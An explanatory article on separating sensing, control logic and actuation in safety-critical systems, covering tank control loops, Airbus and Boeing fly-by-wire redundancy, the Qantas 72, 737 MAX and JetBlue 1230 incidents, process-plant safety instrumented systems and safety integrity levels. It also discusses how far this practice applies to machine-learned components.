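# Separating sensing, control logic and actuation in safety-critical systems, and whether the practice transfers to machine learning

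## What does it mean to separate sensing, control logic and actuation?

A control system measures some part of the world (sensing), works out a response (control logic) and carries it out (actuation). In safety-critical systems, where a malfunction can injure people or do serious damage, engineers usually build these stages as distinct parts and put independent checks between or beside them. Aircraft flight controls, chemical plants and the computers that send orders to stock exchanges all follow some version of this arrangement. It was developed for parts whose behaviour engineers had specified in advance. Machine-learned parts get their behaviour from training on data, and it is an open question how much of the older practice still works when a control system includes one.

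The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe once its risk falls below the level that society tolerates in that context. Commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, so a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Separation is only one of the practices that keep this risk low, and we can't tell from the overall figure how much it contributes.

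### One loop, three stages

An operator wants to keep the water in a four-metre-tall tank at a level of 2.0 metres, a target that control engineers call the set point. Water leaves at the bottom at a rate that varies with demand, and a valve on the inlet lets more in. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' introductory course *PRT 140* breaks the job into four steps: measure the level, compare it with the set point, calculate the change needed, and make the change.

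The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assigns these steps to devices in its 2023 guide to operational technology (the programmable equipment that monitors and runs physical processes). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller feeds the value and the set point into a control algorithm and sends the resulting command to an actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor. The actuator acts directly on the process.

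Suppose that with the inlet valve half open, the inflow matches the usual outflow. A very simple controller could then compute:

valve opening = 50% + 40% × (2.0 − measured level in metres)

If the level reads 2.3 metres, the controller reduces the valve opening to 38%, so less water comes in than goes out and the level sinks back towards 2.0. The next reading is lower, so the controller opens the valve slightly. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each action feeds into the next decision. An open loop would keep the valve at a fixed setting regardless of the water level.

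### Two kinds of separation

Stage separation puts a defined interface between the parts of one control loop. The sensor sends the controller a single number, the level in metres, and an engineer can specify in advance which values are valid. In a four-metre tank, a reading of 7 is impossible, and a jump from 1 to 3 within a second is almost as implausible. Software at the interface can reject such values before the controller uses them. A second check, between the controller and the valve, can block unsafe commands, for example any command to open the valve while the level reads above 3.5 metres. A component that checks a proposed action and can block or replace it is a guard, also called a monitor, gate, shield or safety filter.

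These checks can miss a slow drift in the sensor. If scale builds up on it, for example, its reading can drift below the true level. The controller then keeps the *reading* near 2.0 metres while the actual level rises, and the values at both interfaces look normal until the tank overflows. The 3.5-metre rule doesn't help because it uses the same reading.

Channel separation deals with this case. A channel is one complete path of hardware and software that can perform or check a function on its own. If the tank also has a float switch at 3.5 metres, wired to its own relay and shut-off valve, the drifting sensor can no longer flood the room. According to NIST, process plants use safety instrumented systems with their own sensors, logic and final control elements, and often keep them independent of the ordinary control system so that a failure there does not also disable the protection. Other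 channels duplicate a function instead of checking it, as when several flight computers all calculate the same command.

Good designs separate both stages and channels, so the two kinds of separation are easy to confuse, but each can exist without the other. A tank with one sensor, one controller and one valve has clearly separated stages but only one channel. Two sealed boxes that each convert a raw measurement directly into a valve position, with no readable value in between, would provide two channels without separate stages.

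### What separation buys, and what it costs

Separating sensing, control logic and actuation mainly leaves engineers with a smaller part of the system to worry about. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how builders of conventional systems split the parts that remove or mitigate hazards from the parts that do everything else. They do this to keep the parts that need the strictest assurance small and simple. Assurance means the evidence and argument that justify confidence that dangerous failures will be rarer than a stated bound. Builders then shield the critical parts from the rest, a practice called partitioning. Complexity both causes faults and hides them, so the claim "this tank will not overflow" is far easier to justify for a float switch and a relay than for a controller with scheduling, remote access and an energy-saving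 mode.

Interfaces also limit how far trouble spreads. In an oil refinery or a power station, local controllers each run a piece of the process under a supervisor, and NIST notes that this modular layout reduces the effect of any single fault on the whole. Testing gets easier too. An engineer can feed the tank's controller a file of recorded levels without touching any water, and can swap the sensor for another model that reports metres over the same range. (The swap still calls for some retesting of the whole loop. A slower sensor can make a previously steady loop oscillate.)

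But every added part brings its own hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system. It mitigates the hazard of fire, but its designers must work out what happens when it fails. The tank's second valve can close when it shouldn't and cut off the supply to whatever draws on the tank. Boundaries around components also do little to prevent accidents in which each part meets its requirements but the parts interact in ways nobody anticipated. Bloomfield and Rushby count the loss of Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control function among the accidents in which such interactions played a part, sometimes together with a component fault. They attribute many accidents of this kind to engineers who drew the system's boundary too narrowly and left out the people and organisations around it.

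### Faults, errors, failures and independence

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard engineering definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

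In the tank, the scale on the sensor is the fault, and the low value inside the sensor's electronics is the error. The sensor fails when it sends that value out. For the controller, the sensor's failure is an external fault, which produces an error in the controller's state and then a wrong command. The chain continues until water spills onto the floor. Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure therefore depends on which component's boundary we consider, and a check at any boundary could break the chain.

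Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites a bad value before using it or a redundant part makes up for it. Some faults lie dormant for years, like a bug in the controller that only matters when the level reads exactly zero. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy its written specification and still fail, because the specification did not adequately describe what the system had to do. They also note that the mechanisms that detect failures can themselves go wrong, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real failure. Any guard has both problems, and reducing one usually makes the other worse.

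Independence can mean that one component cannot cause another to fail, or that no single cause can make both fail. Avižienis and colleagues describe the first as a range from total dependence, where any failure of B makes A fail, to complete independence, where B cannot cause A to fail. The float switch is independent of the tank's controller in this first sense. But a flood in the control room, the failure of a shared power supply or a misprint in a drawing used for both installations could disable the two together, even though neither can make the other fail. This is a common-cause failure, and where it is possible, multiplying the two channels' separate failure probabilities underestimates the chance that both fail.

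### Stopping safely and carrying on

A fail-safe system responds to a failure by entering a safe state, one in which operators can leave it without causing harm. A spring might close the tank's inlet valve when the power fails, for instance. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of a failed train that stops. The passengers are late and someone has to take the train out of service, but nobody gets hurt.

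Stopping is safe only if the process can do without whatever stopped. If the tank supplies cooling water to a chemical reactor, closed may be the most dangerous position for the inlet valve. An aircraft in flight has no safe state until it has landed, so its controls must be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a failure. The certification guidance that Bloomfield and Rushby cite classes a failure condition as catastrophic if it would prevent "continued safe flight and landing", and requires such conditions to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of an aircraft type.

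The distinction affects how many channels a design needs. Two are enough for a system that can stop safely, because it can shut down when they disagree and engineers can work out later which one was wrong. To keep running, a system must identify the faulty channel during operation and still have a working one left. Real systems don't always fit either category. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a full nuclear shutdown can require automatic initiation followed by work from expert operators. A self-driving car can always brake hard, but that is the wrong response to many road hazards.

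### What is different about a learned component

A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. It can occupy any position in the loop. Supervised learning fits a mapping from inputs to known labels (for example, from an image to "pedestrian"), which suits sensing. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error with rewards to produce a policy, which is a controller that maps observed states to actions. A language model is first trained to predict the next word of a text.

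Suppose the tank's owner replaces the level sensor with a camera and a neural network trained on 50,000 photographs of the tank, each labelled with the true level. The written requirement can still be to report the level to within two centimetres, but the engineers collect photographs and train the network on them instead of turning the requirement into rules. The National Academies committee describes a learned component's specification as its set of training examples, and notes that it is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. For inputs outside that set, engineers have to assume that an image between two training images yields a level between their labels, which is a kind of smoothness. Some learning algorithms do not reliably behave that way.

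The committee lists several ways this goes wrong. A network can learn an accidental regularity. Engineers found, for example, that one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. If every photograph of a nearly full tank happened to come from the night shift, the camera network could learn to detect lamp glare instead of the waterline. Training also tends to minimise the average error, which means giving up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones. This is especially dangerous for the tank, because levels above 3.5 metres hardly ever occur in the data and are the only ones that threaten a flood. A third problem is distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and what the component encounters in use. It often affects medical imaging systems that are trained on data from a university hospital and then used at a hospital with very different patients.

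With ordinary software, an engineer who suspected such a problem could read the code. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers cannot yet do this with a neural network, which holds millions or billions of individually adjusted weights. No strong method exists to guarantee that a network that works on its training examples will work on all similar ones. In their June 2025 revision, they acknowledged progress in matching clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but judged it some way short of the understanding that assurance requires. Testing alone cannot provide that assurance at the failure rates aviation demands.

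None of this changes the interface. The camera network still outputs a level in metres, the range check still applies to it, and the float switch works as before. However, designers can lose the separation between stages without deciding to give it up if they train a single network to go from image to valve position. Such a network need not contain anything that corresponds to a level reading, so there may be nothing between sensing and control logic to check.

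### Containing a component or trusting it

There are two broad ways to get a safe tank out of an unreliable camera. One is to leave the camera alone and rely on the float switch, so that the tank will not overflow whatever the network does. The other is to improve the camera network, with better data, more careful training, more searching tests and alarms for unfamiliar images, until its readings deserve belief. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first the dependability perspective and the second the trustworthiness perspective. (The labels are a little unfortunate, as they admit, because their own field has long treated the two words as synonyms.)

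Bloomfield and Rushby favour containment, mainly because they do not think anyone can currently assure the absence of faults in a learned component. They regard proposals for AI with guaranteed safety as speculative, and complain that work on trustworthiness often lacks a realistic assessment of the possible harms and of how much confidence is needed that those harms have been eliminated. The methods they recommend for machine learning are very similar to those engineers have used for years when they had to put bought-in software of uncertain pedigree into critical products.

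The weak point of containment is that a guard needs its own way to sense the hazard. For water in a tank, a float that costs a few dollars is enough. Nobody has an equally simple detector that is good enough for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, so a guard for a self-driving car may itself need learned perception, and its developers would then have to justify some trust in that perception. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat their two perspectives as ends of a spectrum. A design's place on it depends on how much its assurance argument relies on the learned parts, from not at all to fully. They picture layers of guards, in which a guard that uses some machine learning is backed by a simpler one, down to a guard that engineers can build and check by conventional means.

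The National Academies committee leans further towards the other end of Bloomfield and Rushby's spectrum. It finds that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, and concludes that developers must redesign them to hold a verified level of accuracy throughout the operating domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. But it advises developers to set a component's accuracy target by weighing the cost of more data against the cost and complexity of mitigating the component's errors elsewhere in the design. In practice, a team that follows this advice chooses its place on the spectrum separately for each component, based partly on cost.

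## How do fly-by-wire aircraft separate and check their controls?

On older airliners, cables and rods carry the pilot's movements to the control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft. A fly-by-wire aircraft replaces most of this linkage with computers, which read the pilot's controls and send electrical commands to the actuators. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, traces civil fly-by-wire back to Concorde, which had an analogue version with a mechanical back-up. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner in which digital computers controlled all the surfaces in normal flight. If these computers stop working or send wrong commands, the pilots can lose control of the aircraft.

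### From the sidestick to the elevator

Suppose a pilot in cruise pulls back on the sidestick, the small joystick that Airbus uses instead of a control column. The stick sends an electrical signal to a flight control computer, which in normal operation treats it as a request for a load factor, the ratio of lift to the aircraft's weight. Steady level flight is 1 g, and a gentle pull might correspond to 1.1 g. The computer compares this request with the aircraft's measured motion and calculates an angle for the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down. It then sends a current to a valve on a hydraulic actuator, which moves the elevators.

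The measurements come mainly from three air data and inertial reference units (ADIRUs). The air data part supplies speed, altitude and angle of attack, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The inertial part supplies the aircraft's attitude and acceleration. As the nose rises, these values change and the computer adjusts the elevators again, forming a closed loop like that of a water tank with a level controller. When the autopilot is on, two separate autopilot computers supply the commands instead of the stick, but the flight control computers still move the surfaces.

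The control logic also limits what the pilot can command. If the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the computers add their own commands to keep the angle of attack below the stall angle. These flight envelope protections act as a guard, but they run in the same computers as the rest of the control logic and use the same sensors. They protect well against pilot error but much less well against a false measurement.

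### The two failure requirements

Traverse and colleagues divide dependability into safety, meaning that the system must not send out wrong signals, and availability, meaning that it must keep working. The US and European rules, as they summarised them in 2006, set two main requirements for failures:

- Any combination of failures with catastrophic consequences must be "extremely improbable", which engineers translate into a probability of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.
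- No single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. For flight controls, this extends to a single failure combined with one that was already present but hidden, and to a jammed surface or pilot control.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. When Traverse and colleagues wrote their paper, fly-by-wire Airbuses had together flown a little over 40 million hours, or 4% of that, so nobody could have confirmed the number by testing. The single-failure rule doesn't depend on such estimates. Even if an engineer calculates that a part will break only once in ten billion hours, the engineer still can't let the aircraft depend on it alone.

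Safety and availability conflict. A computer that disconnects itself at the slightest sign of a fault will rarely send a wrong command, but it will often leave the pilots without its help. Airbus addresses this in two layers. Each computer is fail-safe, so it stops sending commands when something is wrong with it, and the aircraft carries enough computers to stay fail-operational when one stops.

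### Command and monitoring halves

Each Airbus flight control computer is two computers in one box. The command half calculates the surface position and drives the actuator, while the monitoring half checks the command half. Each half has its own processor, memory, input and output circuits, power supply and software. According to Traverse and colleagues, the halves share a box only to make maintenance easier.

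If the command half calculates an elevator angle of 2.0 degrees and the monitoring half calculates 2.1, the computer keeps operating, because two different programs rarely agree exactly. If a fault in the command half's memory then makes it calculate 12 degrees, the gap exceeds the permitted limit, and whichever half detects it opens relays that disconnect the computer from the rest of the aircraft. The monitoring half also switches off a solenoid valve on the actuator, which puts the actuator in standby. This stops the movement even if the command half keeps sending current.

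The two halves can't tell which of them is wrong, but they don't need to, because another computer is waiting.

Setting the permitted gap means trading false alarms against missed failures, as with any guard. Traverse and colleagues say that tuning all the failure detection is difficult in practice. Airbus prefers continuous monitoring to tests during scheduled maintenance because it leaves fewer hidden failures when an aircraft departs, but a monitor that is too "talkative" becomes a burden for the airline.

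The comparison also requires engineers to know in advance how close two correct results should be. Airbus specifies its computers' functions in a graphical language with formally defined symbols, and tools automatically turn much of that specification into code. A trained network has no comparable specification, so it would be much harder to say how much two acceptable answers may differ.

### Handing over to the next computer

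The A320 has two types of flight control computer. The elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) run the more elaborate functions, and the spoiler and elevator computers (SECs) are simpler. On later Airbus types, the equivalents are primary computers (PRIMs) and secondary computers (also abbreviated SECs).

On the A340-600, a long-range airliner that entered service in 2002, any one of four computers can control pitch. PRIM1 normally moves both elevators through actuators on the green hydraulic system, and uses one electric motor to trim the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface to which the elevators are attached. If PRIM1 or one of its actuators fails, PRIM2 takes over using different actuators, on the blue hydraulic system for the left elevator and the yellow system for the right, and a second trim motor. SEC1 is next in line, and control can then pass between the SECs depending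 on how many surfaces each can still control.

So a hand-over can replace the actuation as well as the control logic, and a healthy computer still has something to drive if an actuator breaks. The standby computers are always powered, which lets one take over almost instantly and tends to expose dormant faults before the computer is needed. Traverse and colleagues claim that the hand-over causes at most a limited jerk on the control surfaces.

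Three computers would meet the safety objectives. Airbus added the fourth for a commercial reason, and probably a good one, so that an aircraft can take off with one computer already broken.

The A320 and A380 also have an ultimate back-up, which is mechanical on the A320 and electrical on the A380. The slides *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2004) describe it as a way to keep flying while the crew restores the computers. Airbus claims no credit for it in certification, because the computers are supposed to make its use extremely improbable.

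### Flying with fewer sensors

Spare computers don't help if the measurements are missing. When an Airbus loses sensors, it changes its control law, the set of rules that turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces.

With all three ADIRUs available, the stick commands load factor and the protections keep the aircraft within a safe range of speeds and angles. With only one left, the computers cannot compare it with another ADIRU, so they partially check it against other sources, such as a separate accelerometer. The stick still commands load factor, but warnings replace the automatic protections, as on a conventional aircraft. With no ADIRU, the computers switch to direct mode, in which the stick commands surface positions, scaled only by the setting of the slats and flaps (the panels that extend from the wing for take-off and landing). The aircraft then handles much like one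 without fly-by-wire.

Each step needs less information and gives the pilots less help. The simplest law also takes over if the aircraft's measured state is far outside the range for which Airbus certified it, because the more complex laws might respond badly there.

This fallback is sensible, but it gives the crew more work when something has already failed. In 2009, ice blocked the speed probes on Air France 447, and the computers switched to a control law without full stall protection. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recover.

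### Faults that spare computers share

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four pitch computers fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail in the same hour is (10⁻⁴)⁴, or 10⁻¹⁶, which is far below the limit the rules set. If a shared defect also disables all four once in ten million hours, the chance rises to about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit, and adding a fifth or sixth identical computer would barely reduce it.

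The rules, in the version that Traverse and colleagues describe, deal with design faults mainly by demanding a strict development process, and contain no clear requirement that a design tolerate such faults. Airbus follows the strictest version of that process and also makes its computers dissimilar. On the A380, the PRIMs and SECs use different processors, and their programmers use different automatic coding tools. The SECs have a simpler specification as well, with fewer protections and less attention to passenger comfort, which Traverse and colleagues regard as making them more robust. Counting the command and monitoring halves separately, a PRIM and a SEC together contain four different pieces of software. (Whether different software really fails independently is a question that researchers have tested, with discouraging results.)

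Keeping redundant systems dissimilar takes continued effort. Airbus used to let the two design teams pick their electronic components independently and relied on them to pick different ones. As the number of suppliers fell, the teams became increasingly likely to choose the same parts, so they now coordinate to choose different ones. Airbus also keeps redundant equipment physically apart, so that debris from a burst engine is less likely to hit all of it.

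Two incidents in airline service persuaded Traverse and colleagues that the effort was worthwhile. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and both ELACs overheated and shut down, because a batch of the computers contained a component that didn't quite meet its specified temperature range. On an A340, an unusual failure of one hardware component trapped the logic of all three PRIMs until a reset cleared it. In both cases the differently built secondary computers were still available. Two incidents are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, but they show that identical computers can fail together in ordinary service.

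The dissimilarity has limits, though. The two halves of one Airbus computer have basically the same hardware design, and all the computers depend on the same air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs).

### Voting on the Boeing 777

*Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes the central concept of Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner as triple redundancy for all hardware resources: computing, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths. The 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three internal lanes built around processors of different makes, so nine processors take part in the calculation.

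All three computers work at the same time and exchange their results. If they calculate elevator angles of 2.0, 2.1 and 12 degrees, the system uses the middle value, 2.1. The wrong result never reaches the elevator, no hand-over is needed, and the agreement between the other two results shows which one is faulty. An Airbus computer, by contrast, has to detect a disagreement between its halves and disconnect before another computer takes over.

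Voting masks one wrong result among three, but it selects a wrong value if two computers share it. Boeing used different processors and compilers in the three lanes but wrote the source code only once, so a mistake in it would reach all nine processors. The aircraft can bypass the primary computers and drive the surfaces directly from the pilots' controls, a simpler fallback similar in purpose to Airbus's direct mode.

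Both designs satisfy the same requirements, and neither is obviously better. The three failures described below had more to do with what the computers had in common than with how many there were.

### Qantas 72: a false measurement that passed the filter

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs) began sending intermittent false values on all flight parameters. Two minutes later, the primary computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by commanding the aircraft to pitch down, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the investigation report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. FlightGlobal, citing the ATSB's findings, reported that the command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone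 without a seat belt against the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later.

The other two ADIRUs were working, and the computers had a filter to handle such disagreements. When one angle-of-attack value differed too much from the median of the three, the computers ignored it and kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. A single short spike therefore did no harm, and the computers would reject a source whose error lasted. But if a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers accepted it as a real measurement. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the ATSB as saying that the algorithm was generally very effective but could not handle several spikes from one ADIRU 1.2 seconds apart.

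The false value indicated an imminent stall, so the protections pushed the nose down. The part of the control logic meant to prevent a dangerous angle of attack therefore caused the accident. Comparing a command half with a monitoring half offers little defence against this, because if both accept the same false measurement, both will calculate the same wrong elevator angle.

The sensor channels stayed separate, so the faulty ADIRU did not corrupt the other two, and good data was available throughout. But the check between sensing and control logic failed, which let one faulty unit out of three move the elevators.

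Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011) quotes the ATSB's finding that this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340 in which the algorithm's design limitation led to a pitch-down command. Airbus afterwards redesigned the algorithm. The investigators never established why the ADIRU produced the spikes, and concluded only that a rare internal or external event probably triggered them. The redesign still makes sense, because a filter has to cope with bad data whatever its cause.

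### The 737 MAX: one sensor with control of the stabiliser

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. The problem was the software's specification, which the software followed correctly. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* instead attributes the crashes to "defective software", which is how most people remember them.

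Pilots of the 737 MAX move the elevators through cables and hydraulics, so it isn't a fly-by-wire aircraft in the Airbus sense. But one of its software functions, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), took readings from a sensor and moved a control surface in response. Boeing had fitted larger engines further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. MCAS compensated by trimming the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack got too high.

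The aircraft had two angle-of-attack vanes, one on each side of the nose, and two flight control computers. On any given flight, MCAS ran in one computer and used the vane on that computer's side, without comparing its reading with the other vane's. On Lion Air 610 the left vane read about 21 degrees too high, and Indonesian investigators traced the error to a faulty calibration during an earlier repair. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots trimmed it back up, and after a five-second pause MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the pilots lost control. A false reading from one vane also triggered MCAS repeatedly on the Ethiopian flight.

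The rule against catastrophic single failures should have prevented this, but it applies only to failures that the manufacturer has classed as catastrophic. In its safety analysis, Boeing had put unwanted MCAS activation in a milder category, assuming that pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds. Boeing underestimated how hard it would be for pilots to diagnose the problem while false readings set off several other warnings. Because Boeing misclassified the hazard, the rule did not require a second sensor.

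The aircraft did have physical separation. The second vane sent reasonable readings throughout both flights, and the pilots had switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor. But the MCAS control logic did not use the second vane. Boeing's redesign compares the two vanes and disables MCAS when they disagree by too much. It also limits MCAS to one activation for each high-angle event and prevents it from moving the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. Those last two restrictions would limit the effect of a false activation even if both vanes were wrong.

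### JetBlue 1230: a vulnerable software version

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) text reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an unaffiliated search site. Of the 124 people on board, 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Earlier counts were lower. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported that 15 people went to hospital, and AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* records 10 injuries in the NTSB's first notice.

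It is also unclear what the second ELAC did. JetBlue's fault report, quoted by AeroInside, identified ELAC 2 as the cause, and mechanics replaced it. In *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, France's air accident investigation bureau (BEA) relayed preliminary information from the US authorities that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover". The two accounts are compatible, because a fault in ELAC 2 could have triggered a switchover, but they suggest different weaknesses. Either a faulty computer moved the elevator before its monitoring half cut it off, or the switchover itself disturbed the elevator, in which case the jerk was not as limited as Airbus intended.

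On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Its alert to airlines that day, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (Airbus, 2025), limited the problem to one type of elevator aileron computer (ELAC) running software version L104. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could load the aircraft's structure beyond its strength. Airlines had to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. Some could load the older software, while others had to replace the computers. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) estimated that about 6,000 aircraft might need the fix. Regulators in Europe and the United States made the change mandatory the same day.

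The official documents describe the cause more cautiously than Airbus did. The NTSB refers to "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor", based on a preliminary assessment by Airbus. In July 2026 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which again names an ELAC malfunction only as a possible contributing factor and doesn't mention radiation. The directive keeps the ban on L104 for the affected aircraft and allows airlines to install later approved versions. Some of the passengers have sued, alleging that JetBlue already knew about a fleet-wide problem with ELAC switchovers, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. As far as the public record shows, no court has tested that claim.

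A software update could make a computer more sensitive to radiation. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that a high-energy particle can flip a single bit in a chip, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Error-correcting memory repairs many such flips, but not those in the processor's own registers and cache. The main defence is redundancy, because a particle that hits one channel leaves the others unharmed, and comparing the channels exposes the difference.

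Software can add another layer of protection. Daniels worked on the A380's landing gear system, where his team kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the other two. He suspects that L104 introduced functions that the other channel did not cross-check and that lacked enough protection of this kind. He labels this as a guess, and the NTSB's investigation was still open when he wrote in May 2026. Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?* quotes a BBC report that neutrons leave no trace of their passage, so the cause may remain hard to establish. In the same report, Airbus describes its software fix as refreshing the corrupted value quickly enough that it cannot affect the controls.

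The separation between the autopilot and the flight control computers worked, and the autopilot stayed engaged and brought the nose back within seconds. The checks inside and between the ELACs did not prevent the movement, whichever account of the switchover turns out to be right. If Airbus's explanation is correct, the second ELAC was also a weaker backup than it appeared. The alert called for airlines to change both ELACs on every affected aircraft, because both ran L104. A particle would normally strike only one of them at a time, but a single software update had given both the same vulnerability, so the computer taking over could fail in the same way as the one dropping out.

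## Why do process plants keep a second, independent safety system?

Unlike an airliner in flight, a refinery or fuel depot can usually stop safely, and process plants use a separate system to stop them. The ordinary control system keeps the plant running, while the safety instrumented system monitors for dangerous conditions and trips the plant (forces it into a safe state) when it detects one.

### Control and protection

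The float switch at 3.5 metres in the water tank, with its own relay and shut-off valve, is a very small safety instrumented system. Engineers call the relay the logic solver and the valve the final element. In a large plant, the logic solver is often a programmable controller built for safety work.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, use almost the same example: a storage tank whose control system sets the filling rate. If the control system wrongly opens the valve, the tank can overfill. Because the control system caused the danger, it would be unwise to rely on it to end the danger as well.

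Under technical guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), an operating company must count failure of the ordinary control system as a possible cause of an accident, and may not count that system as protection against the same accident. Unless the company treats the control system as safety-related, it also may not claim a dangerous failure rate lower than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A company that can tolerate an overflow only once in 10,000 years therefore needs other protection that makes an overflow about 1,000 times less frequent. An operator responding to an alarm provides little of that reduction, because HSE typically assumes that the operator fails to take the right action one time in ten. It accepts one in a hundred only where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms and training.

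A safety instrumented system that fails once in 1,000 demands would supply the missing factor, but only if it fails independently of the control system. HSE's long list of things that can undermine this independence includes shared power supplies, cable routes, rooms, maintenance procedures and staff.

Protection takes two forms, trips and interlocks. A trip overrides the control system when a measurement crosses a limit, and normally stays in force until someone resets it. An interlock sits between control logic and actuation, where it blocks any command that would create a hazard, and it releases by itself once the condition clears.

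The separation also lets engineers change the control system fairly freely, as long as the changes don't trigger the safety system more often than its designers expected. In principle, they could even replace the control logic with a learned component. HSE's guidance, written when parts of the main international standard were still drafts, treats direct process control by a learning system as novel and calls for a risk assessment.

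### Safety integrity levels

The main standard is IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in general. IEC 61511 is the version for the process industries. Both grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4.

For functions that a plant needs no more than about once a year, the measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails when needed. For functions in frequent or continuous use, it is the number of dangerous failures per hour. PR electronics, a manufacturer of industrial electronics, gives the bands from IEC 61511 as follows. The middle column is the reciprocal of the probability of failure on demand.

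| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The lowest hourly failure rate, 10⁻⁹, is also the limit for catastrophic failures of an airliner. At the other end of the scale, IEC 61511 does not cover functions that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less, as HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* explains.

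Engineers use a hazard analysis to set the required level. Suppose they estimate that the control system will overfill a tank once in ten years, and the company can tolerate an overflow once in 5,000 years. The protection may then fail at most once in 500 demands, a probability of 0.002, so the company needs a SIL 2 function.

A SIL applies to a complete function, such as "close the inlet when the level reaches 3.5 metres". Manufacturers also sell individual sensors and controllers labelled with a SIL. HSE finds these labels useful, but still expects the plant's operator to confirm that the whole function meets its target SIL.

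### How long a failure stays hidden

A seized float switch behaves like a working one until the water reaches it. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. They look for such failures with a proof test, in which someone exercises the function to see whether it works.

Suppose a level sensor suffers dangerous undetected failures at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one in about 114 years, and the plant tests it once a year, so the test interval T is 8,760 hours. A failure is equally likely at any time of year, so on average it stays hidden for half a year before a test reveals it. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore:

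λT/2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻³

The sensor would miss about one demand in 230. Testing it monthly would reduce this to about one in 2,700. As a rule of thumb, HSE recommends a test interval about ten times shorter than both the average time between failures and the expected time between demands.

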